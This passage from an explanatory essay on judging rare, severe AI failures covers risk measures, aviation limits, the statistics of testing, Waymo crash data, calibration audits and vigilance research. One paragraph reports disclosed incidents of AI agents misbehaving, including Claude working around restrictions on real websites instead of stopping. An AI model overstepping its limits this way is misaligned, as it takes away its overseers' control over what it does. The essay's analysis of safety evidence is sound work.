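where F⁻¹(τ) is the loss that a share τ of cases do not exceed. For the triage tools, the worst 1% is 100 patients. With Tool A, all 100 suffer one unit of harm, so the mean is 1. With Tool B, two suffer 500 units, 48 suffer one unit and 50 suffer none, for a mean of about 10.5.

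Maximin is stricter still. A person who follows it compares the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. The three rules part company as the harm of a severe error changes:

| Harm of a severe error | Lower average harm | Lower average in the worst 1% | Less bad worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Tool B | Tool B | Tool A |
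| 50 | Tool B | Tool A | Tool A |
| 500 | Tool A | Tool A | Tool A |

Tool A is the better choice on expected harm above the earlier break-even figure of 76, and on conditional value at risk above 26. Between those figures, a hospital has to decide whether to give more weight to average harm across all its patients or to harm among the 1% who fare worst.

Both alternatives to the average have weaknesses. The figure of 10.5 for Tool B is based on two patients, and a third severe error in place of a correct answer would raise it to 15.5. *READY or Not* (2026), which offers conditional value at risk as an optional test before a firm deploys AI agents, warns that such estimates are weak when few cases fall in the tail. It also requires evaluators to fix the loss function and the size of the tail before they see the results, so that they can't choose a tail that suits them. Maximin ignores how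 unlikely the worst case is. If Tool A could make a severe error once in a billion patients, its worst case would be as bad as Tool B's, and maximin would give no reason to prefer Tool A.

A limit on one kind of bad outcome can make another kind worse. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) trained AI agents to defend a simulated computer network and counted an episode as catastrophic if the average alert level passed a set threshold. In one unconstrained system, 3.5% of episodes were catastrophic. A constrained version had no catastrophic episodes, but its average score was lower, and its mean score in the worst 10% of episodes was −9,694, compared with −5,864 for the unconstrained system.

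### Weighing the worse outcomes more heavily

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a compromise. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that rational decisions depend on attitudes to risk as well as on utilities and probabilities. Under her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a person orders the outcomes from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ) and calculates

REU = u(x₁) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ r(pᵢ) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

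where pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The person starts from the worst utility and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight r that reflects how much they care about gains they might not get. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less. The one-in-1,000 risk of losing 10,000 then has a value of

−10,000 + 0.999² × 10,000 ≈ −20

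so the hospital would accept a certain loss of up to 20 to avoid it, without having to exaggerate L.

This explains the hospital's preference but does little to separate two AIs that both fail rarely. For small probabilities, squaring roughly doubles the weight of every loss, mild or severe, so the break-even harm for a severe triage error moves only from 76 to about 75. A steeper r would give losses more weight, but it would still increase the weight of rare mild errors and rare severe ones by about the same factor.

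The theory also violates independence, the most disputed of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Independence requires that if a person prefers one gamble to another, adding the same chance of a third outcome to both should not reverse the preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opponents argue that people who violate it can make plans they later abandon and can turn down free information. With AI, that would sometimes mean refusing a free check.

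### Losses that end all later gains

Some losses can't be made up later because they stop the activity altogether, which risk analysts call ruin. Suppose an AI tool provides a clinic with 5 units of benefit a day but has a one-in-10,000 daily chance of an error that would close the clinic for good. If closure does 20,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 2 a day and the tool looks worthwhile. But if the clinic also does 50 units of good a day and would otherwise have stayed open for ten years, closure loses a further 182,500 units. The expected harm is then about 20 a day, which exceeds the tool's benefit.

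Expected harm gives the right answer here once L includes the lost future. Critics can reply that it still permits a series of gambles, each good on average, that almost certainly ends in ruin. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a person on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1% cut in the probability that the ticket works, and then repeats the offer. Each trade raises the expected number of years almost tenfold. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night. Someone who capped the total risk at 10% would have stopped after 105 trades.

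A defender of expected harm can avoid this by denying that ten times as many years are always ten times as good. That is plausible for happy years in a single life, but a similar claim about deaths is harder to defend, because the last million victims of a disaster matter as much as the first million.

### When many users fail together

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a one-in-1,000 chance per day of an AI failure that causes a loss of 10,000. Their combined expected loss is 10,000 a day. If they use unrelated systems that fail independently, a typical day has one failure, and ten or more happen on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If they all use one model that fails everywhere at once, nothing goes wrong on 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day it fails at all 1,000 hospitals and the loss is ten million, so the expected loss is still 10,000 a day.

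Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) set out this concern formally. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises their paper, institutions that share a model make perfectly correlated errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that several AI agents built on the same model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, so a second agent that checks the first may add little protection.

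Buying from different companies may not prevent models from failing together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In a study of AI agents in financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. The paper cites as a precedent the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value. Real markets have features that could amplify or dampen the effect, so it is uncertain how large the danger is outside the study.

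Defenders of expected harm can partly answer this by arguing that a thousand simultaneous failures may do more than 1,000 times the harm of one, because no neighbouring hospital can take the patients. If so, correlation raises the expected loss, and an analyst who adds up the hospitals one by one will underestimate it. But someone has to calculate the loss for the whole system, and no single hospital has a reason to do so. *R-BED* asks organisations to run a stress test as well, in which they describe a severe but plausible scenario, such as the failure of a shared component, and ask whether they could withstand it. They don't have to give the scenario a probability.

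### How aviation limits catastrophic failure

Aircraft regulators combine both approaches. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by severity and sets a maximum probability for each class. The limits are given as orders of magnitude, averaged over flight hours.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
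|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity. If each class were 100 times as harmful as the one before, the caps would allow the same expected harm in every class. But the guidance also goes beyond expected harm in two ways. A manufacturer can't offset an excessive risk of catastrophe by reducing minor faults. And with narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if its calculated probability is below one in a billion. Engineers usually get such low figures by calculating the chance that several failures happen together,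 so the guidance also asks them to confirm that a common cause, such as a design error, could not produce all of those failures at once.

The one-in-a-billion figure came from a fairly rough calculation. In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to certify Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Proving this for all hazards together was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours. The FAA says its figures are not targets for accident rates. It has kept them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

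Regulators haven't settled on comparable figures for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the practice of leading AI developers with aviation's limit and with a UK nuclear rule that treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. The developers mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain things, as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises terms such as "meaningful uplift", which is used to describe help with biological weapons, as vague. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public should help decide acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and reports that no major jurisdiction has done so.

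Copying aviation's number would not be enough, because its meaning depends on the unit. One catastrophic failure in a billion requests would mean one a day for a service that handles a billion requests daily. Such a low rate might also be impossible to measure.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

If L has no upper limit, far-fetched dangers can dominate any calculation of expected harm. The blog post *Pascal’s Mugging* describes a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people unless paid five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number of threatened victims can grow much faster than the probability of the threat being real shrinks, so a strict calculation favours paying.

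The same reasoning could rule out any AI. Suppose someone claims that a spelling checker has one chance in 10²⁰ of setting off events that kill 10³⁰ future people. The expected toll is ten billion deaths, which no improvement in spelling could justify. One reply is that refusing the spelling checker might be just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. But they may not cancel exactly, and with numbers this large, even a tiny difference would decide the question. Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* describes a more credible version of such a claim, made by a mugger who uses research on threats to humanity's long-term future.

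Ignoring probabilities below some threshold is the obvious remedy, but it is risky for a system with many users. If a million people each use the system once and ignore any risk below one in 100,000, they will all ignore a one-in-a-million failure that will probably happen to at least one of them. Beckstead and Thomas identify a deeper difficulty, which is that any outcome, described in enough detail, consists of many variants that each fall below the threshold. They consider a version that instead discounts the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. This avoids the problem of variants but would also discount the rare disasters that worry critics of expected harm.

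They show that every theory of risky choice faces this dilemma. It must be either reckless, giving up any sure benefit for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one, or timid, refusing any gain, however large, to avoid some tiny increase in risk. A theory can avoid both only by denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A similar choice arises for harms. Risk-weighted utility doesn't help, because a large enough payoff can make up for any positive weight, however small. Pascal's mugging is therefore a problem for expected harm, but it doesn't show that some other rule avoids trouble.

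### What precaution costs

Limits on the worst outcomes face the opposite complaint, that they forbid too much. The strong form of the precautionary principle calls for regulating an activity that might be dangerous even without proof that significant harm is likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, called this form "literally paralyzing" because regulation and inaction both create risks, so it forbids both. A hospital that bans a diagnostic AI because it might miss a fatal illness must rely on doctors who might miss one too. If every risk of death is unacceptable, the hospital can't permit either.

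In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defended a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. On that ground, precaution corrects errors in how people judge expected harm rather than replacing expected harm as the standard.

Another objection is that worst-case rules ignore the benefits people give up. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) compares two options. The first offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of a terrible outcome. The second is certain to turn out badly, but never quite as badly as the first option's worst case. Someone following maximin would choose the second because its worst outcome is less bad. Sunstein notes that eliminating AI's worst cases would likewise sacrifice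 large gains in health, safety and wealth.

Sunstein thinks this objection fails against maximin's more careful defenders, because the example supplies probabilities and these defenders intend the rule for situations where nobody has any. The philosopher John Rawls gave three conditions for using it: the probabilities are unknown or very uncertain, people care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the alternatives could have outcomes they can hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner later built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic, which would exclude the mugger. The second condition is hard to meet here because people do care about what a useful AI would give them, and maximin is least controversial when they lose little by following it. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and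 how much people would lose by guarding against it. It may be possible to answer both questions even when the probabilities are unknown.

### When the two views recommend different actions

On both views, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, and Tool A is the better choice when a severe error does 500 units of harm. Both views also imply that a hospital should switch off an AI whose errors are as severe as its doctors' and more frequent.

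Minimising expected loss and limiting the worst losses lead to different choices when protection costs more than the expected harm it prevents. In the checking example, the expected loss was about 12 per case with a check and 10 without one, but the check cuts the mean loss in the worst 0.1% of cases from 10,000 to about 5,250. A hospital that handles thousands of such cases and could absorb each loss has little reason to pay for this. It has a much stronger reason if a single loss could close it or the same error could strike every hospital at once, provided that the check would still work then. A properly calculated L should account for part of that reason, but how much more to pay for protection is a judgement about risk that the expected loss can't settle.

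The views also differ when the failure rate is uncertain. Suppose an error costs 10,000, doing the work by hand costs 20 per case, and the AI's failure rate is known only to be between 0.01% and 0.5%, with a best estimate of 0.1%. At that estimate, the AI's expected harm is 10 per case, so a hospital that minimises expected harm would use it. A more cautious hospital could apply a version of maximin that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for uncertain probabilities, which judges each option by its worst expected result within the range. The AI's expected harm at a 0.5% failure rate is 50, so this hospital would do the work by hand. If new evidence put the failure rate below 0.2%, both hospitals would use the AI.

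## How can anyone know that severe failures are rare?

The cautious hospital and the less cautious one in the last example disagreed because they knew the AI's failure rate only to within a factor of 50. Such uncertainty is normal for a reliable system. An AI that errs in one case out of ten will make about 100 errors in a test of 1,000 cases, which is enough to estimate its failure rate fairly well. An AI that errs once in a million cases will almost certainly make none, but the same is true of one that errs ten times as often, so the test can't distinguish between them. Severe failures are usually rarer than failures in general, so their rate is harder to estimate.

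### The rule of three

Suppose an AI has failure rate p, and a tester runs it on n independent cases of the kind it will meet in real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a result with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. A person who has used a chatbot 300 times without a serious error can rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

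The number of trials needed also grows with the severity of an error. If an error costs L and the most expected harm a decision-maker will accept is h per case, the upper bound on the error rate has to be below h/L, which takes 3L/h clean trials. In the hospital example, an error cost 10,000 and doing the work by hand cost 20 per case, so 1,500 clean trials would be enough to prefer the AI. If an error cost ten million, it would take 1.5 million trials.

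A good system can fail such a test. An AI with a true failure rate of one in ten million is ten times better than a one-in-a-million standard requires, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million trials. After one failure, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to establish the same bound.

The rule also holds only if testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n, a serious problem for silent failures. If the three million trials are minor variations on 1,000 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 1,000 trials would.

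### Systems that nobody could test for long enough

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testing would take to reveal rare failures in aircraft software. If a program had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate. Confirming even aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure.

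They also examined a shortcut, in which a statistical model extrapolates from the improvement after past bug fixes to estimate the reliability of the corrected program. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Running several separately written programs together didn't solve the problem either, because nobody could show by experiment that they would fail independently at such low rates. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability are scientifically justified.

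Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely but run quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to about 1.3 years. This exception may not apply to an AI that advises on a few important decisions, because testers also have to determine whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, checking three million answers would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

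### Self-driving cars, then and now

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving, according to a passage from the report quoted by Smith (2018) in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because roughly 96 deaths would have to occur. Paddock said at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

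Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of driverless cars before they went on sale. That still holds for testing before release, but companies have since driven much further by carrying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. Over that distance, its cars were involved in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 94% fewer than the roughly 50 expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

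Waymo had no serious crashes in three of the cities, but how low a crash rate this establishes depends on how many miles it drove in each. The table gives the upper bounds on the rate, calculated with the rule of three.

| City | Driverless miles | 95% upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human drivers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.19 | 0.17 |
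| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Los Angeles is the only city where the clean record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo calculates that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the distance its cars drove in Atlanta, so a driver no better than average would have had a clean record there about 30% of the time. Atlanta's data do show significantly fewer injury crashes of any severity, which are common enough to measure over a shorter distance. But inferring from this that the worst crashes are also rarer assumes that whatever prevents minor injuries also prevents deaths.

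A separate study supports the finding on injuries. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. But that distance assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also used a national death rate, which isn't a fair comparison for taxis on city streets. In its results up to March, Waymo did not report fatal crashes separately because it had driven too few miles for statistical significance.

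Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, since dividing the miles among versions would leave too few to judge each one. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months has the same problem. Evidence from old versions can support confidence in a new one only if the changes haven't introduced new kinds of failure.

### Can testers verify an AI's confidence?

An AI's stated confidence can guide decisions about individual cases only if it is accurate. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) analyses how many tests it takes to verify this, and concludes that "better models are harder to audit." It studies calibration error, the average gap between an AI's stated confidence and how often it is right at that level of confidence. Calibration error is different from failure rate, since even an AI that often errs can be well calibrated.

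To measure calibration error, a tester sorts answers into groups with similar stated confidence and compares each group's accuracy with that confidence. Narrow groups contain few answers, so chance has a large effect on each comparison. Wide groups contain more answers, but may combine some where the AI is overconfident with others where it is underconfident, so that the gaps cancel out. Let ε be the AI's error rate, m the number of test answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and s the fastest rate at which the gap can change as confidence changes. With the best choice of group size, the error in the tester's estimate is roughly

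(sε / m)^(1/3)

Wang proves that no method based on a random sample of answers can do better in the worst case, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. He calls this passive testing. In active testing, the tester chooses which levels of confidence to sample as results come in, and the error falls to roughly

√(ε / m)

Both errors shrink as the AI improves, so Wang's conclusion depends on requiring a more precise estimate for a better AI. For a fixed precision δ, passive testing needs about sε/δ³ answers, so a better AI needs fewer. But if an AI errs once in 1,000 cases, an estimate to within one percentage point can't distinguish 99.9% confidence from 99%. Wang therefore requires δ to shrink in proportion to the error rate ε. Setting δ = ε gives s/ε² answers for passive testing and 1/ε for active testing. With s = 1 and constant factors left out, the numbers are as follows.

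| AI's error rate | Passive, precision fixed at 1 point | Passive, precision equal to error rate | Active, precision equal to error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The last column resembles the rule of three for a similar reason: a tester who expects to see fewer than about one error has almost no data on errors. Wang finds that no method can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate when the expected number of errors, m × ε, is well below 1. Confirming that an AI rarely fails takes about 3/ε error-free trials, so passively verifying its confidence is far harder than verifying its average failure rate.

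The problem is worse for small groups of cases. Wang shows that verifying calibration for a group that makes up 5% of the population takes 20 times as many answers. The same applies to severe cases if they are 5% of the total and the tester samples at random.

Wang also proves that unmarked answers can't show whether an AI is well calibrated, however many the tester collects and even if another AI judges them, because two AIs could give identical answers with identical confidence when only one of them is well calibrated. This is a worst-case result. A second AI that knows the subject may judge most answers correctly, but confirming this requires correct answers from another source.

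These results hold only if the gap changes smoothly with confidence, the test answers are independent, and confidence is concentrated near the AI's true accuracy. A tester who can assume that the gap follows a simple curve needs far fewer answers. Wang tested language models on standard benchmarks, where their error rates were about 4% or higher, so the predictions for much rarer errors rest on theory and simulations. On one set of 14,042 questions, the models were more than 99% confident in 77% to 92% of their answers, which makes it hard to find the rare confident mistake by choosing cases according to confidence.

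### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to predict failures that haven't yet occurred. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so they estimate the probability that a given question produces a harmful answer. Even a probability of one in 10,000 provides evidence about more dangerous questions that the tester hasn't asked. A test that only records whether each answer was a failure misses this evidence.

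They then extrapolate from the most dangerous questions in the sample. For each question, they calculate a score, −ln(−ln q), where q is the probability of a harmful answer. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, as extreme value theory predicts for many distributions. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

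In a hypothetical example, the most dangerous question in 100 has a one-in-10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-10⁴ chance. Asking ten times as many questions has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the next two tenfold increases each do the same, the exponent falls to about 1.8, and the most dangerous question in 100,000 will produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would probably have seen no harmful answers.

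Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with questions asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast the share of questions with a high chance of eliciting a key word in the instructions, when such questions were so rare that the test probably included none. Those forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, compared with more than 1,000 for a simpler statistical model.

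An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten is better than no estimate, but an error that large can easily change a decision. In the hospital example, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, a range that includes the hospital's threshold of 0.2%. The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, whereas attackers adapt to the model's responses. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Because testers have to define the harmful behaviour in advance, the method can't forecast a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

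### What incident reports can establish

Real use reveals failures that testers did not anticipate. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

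These disclosures prove that such failures happen and show what form they take, but not how often they occur. If OpenAI's agents had carried out a million tasks, 19 incidents would mean a rate of 19 per million, with a 95% range of about 11 to 30. If they had carried out a billion, the rate would be about one in 50 million. The count is also a minimum, since it leaves out failures that nobody noticed or disclosed. A company that monitors its agents more closely will find more incidents, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that its agents are less safe.

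Regulators have the same difficulty with self-driving cars. US companies must report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles that a person would probably have reported to the police. Without mileage, it could not calculate a crash rate for either company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that self-driving cars and people have. This comparison requires no mileage data and can reveal distinctive weaknesses, but a type of crash can become a larger share of the total because other types have become rarer.

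Counts can also mislead about trends. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that self-driving vehicles in the US had 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. They drove 3.3 times as far in 2025, so the number of incidents nearly doubled even though the rate fell. A hospital planning its emergency services needs the count, but someone deciding whether to ride in a self-driving vehicle needs the rate.

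### When the safety argument may be wrong

If tests can't establish a tiny failure rate, engineers can still argue for one from the system's design. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the resulting probability holds only if the argument is sound. Its theory could be false, its model could leave something out, or someone could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. By the ordinary rules of probability,

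P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) · P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) · P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in 1,000, the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The overall risk is then about 1,000 times the calculated figure, and a more precise calculation would hardly change it.

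Ord and colleagues illustrated this with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰. It also cites a finding that about one in ten articles in two elite journals contained flawed statistics. Nobody could be sure enough of an argument to justify a figure as small as the physicist's, so most of any remaining risk must come from the chance that the safety assessment is wrong.

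The collider could still have been safe, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails might be extremely small. That chance is usually the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Ord and colleagues' argument is more useful for showing that a tiny probability is unjustified than for replacing it.

Ordinary tests also depend on the test cases resembling real ones. If they do, three million trials without a failure give an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. But if there is a 1% chance that they don't, and the failure rate would then be one in 1,000, this possibility alone adds an expected ten failures per million cases. Collecting another three million cases the same way would not reduce that number, but a smaller test with cases from a different source might.

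### Deciding without a point estimate

The simplest substitute for an unknown failure rate is its upper bound. After 1,500 trials without a failure, the hospital could decide as if the AI's failure rate were 0.2%. This keeps the hospital from assuming the AI is safe when it has little evidence, but it can also lead the hospital to reject good systems. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, so the hospital would do the work by hand even if the AI were perfect.

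A prior, meaning a probability based on what is known before testing, makes use of other evidence. The mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* recommends this approach in reply to Kalra and Paddock. Nobody would develop a self-driving car without taking many precautions, so its author thinks the useful question is how much test driving adds to the confidence that people already had. If earlier evidence is worth a failures in b cases, and a new test finds k failures in n cases, a standard estimate of the failure rate is

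(a + k) / (b + n)

Suppose an optimist's prior is equivalent to having seen one failure in 10,000 cases, and a sceptic's to one in 100. After 1,500 clean trials, they estimate failure rates of one in 11,500 and one in 1,600. Both estimates are below the hospital's threshold of 0.2%, so the optimist and the sceptic can agree to use the AI. But if an error cost ten million, the threshold would be two in a million and neither could justify using it. The optimist would need about 490,000 clean trials and the sceptic almost 500,000. With a stronger prior, the optimist might need no trials, so the decision would depend on whether the evidence behind that prior deserved so much weight.

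The hospital can also limit how many times it uses the system. If a test of n cases without a failure gives an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate, then N further uses have at most about a 3N/n chance of producing a failure. After three million trials without a failure, a hospital that would accept a 10% chance could allow 100,000 uses. If those uses also produced no failures, and someone would have noticed one, it could allow about 103,000 more at the same 10% risk. Expanding this way is slow, and the risk accumulates with each round.

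People can limit the loss from each use of an AI without estimating how often it fails. If an AI agent can spend no more than $100 a day from an account, it can't lose more than $3,000 from the account in 30 days, even if it fails every time. Such a limit works only for losses that someone can cap in advance, and only if the agent can't get around it.

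## How well do people notice events that almost never happen?

A record without failures is good evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed a failure. People who review the output of a reliable AI have to find a few errors among many correct answers. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people do similar tasks, such as monitoring radar, screening baggage and reading medical images. Their research concerns two problems. People detect fewer targets as a watch goes on, which is called the vigilance decrement, and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

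### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe both problems. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) introduces the theory in its simplest form, in which an observer has to say whether a target is present, so there are four possible results.

| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Observer reports a target | Hit | False alarm |
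| Observer reports nothing | Miss | Correct rejection |

For someone reviewing an AI's output, the target is an AI error and a false alarm is a false override.

The theory assumes that every case gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. Cases with a target give more evidence on average, but the amount varies, so some targets look less suspicious than some harmless cases. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. (Doctors use the same word for the hit rate, which is a different quantity.) The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the observer demands before reporting a target, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If both kinds of evidence follow bell curves of equal width,

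hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

An observer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 detects 84% of targets and raises a false alarm in 16% of other cases. If the observer becomes stricter and c rises to 1, hits fall to 50% and false alarms to 2%. If c stays at 0 but the observer becomes less able to tell targets from other cases and d′ falls to 1, hits fall to 69% and false alarms rise to 31%. Hits fall either way, so distinguishing a stricter observer from a less able one also requires the false-alarm rate.

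### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British radar operators on patrol aircraft were missing German submarines. In his test, a clock hand moved in regular steps around a blank white background and occasionally made a double jump, which the observer had to report. His results, published in 1948, showed that detections fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

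Researchers have replicated the decline many times but still disagree about what causes it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the argument to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity itself fell. In 1979 Parasuraman proposed a compromise. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in a much wider range of tasks.

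Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this evidence in 2016. They argued that observers in modern vigilance experiments raise so few false alarms that researchers can't measure any further fall in the false-alarm rate. Suppose an observer's sensitivity (d′) stays at 3 while the response criterion (c) rises from 1 to 1.5 during a watch. The hit rate falls from 69% to 50%. The true false-alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%, but with 100 non-targets in each period, the most likely number of false alarms is zero both times. Researchers can't calculate d′ from a rate of zero, so they commonly count zero as about half a false alarm. The calculated d′ then drops from 3.1 to 2.6, although the observer's sensitivity has not changed.

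To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional lures, the names of animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to the lures, the criterion still became stricter over time, but sensitivity did not decline.

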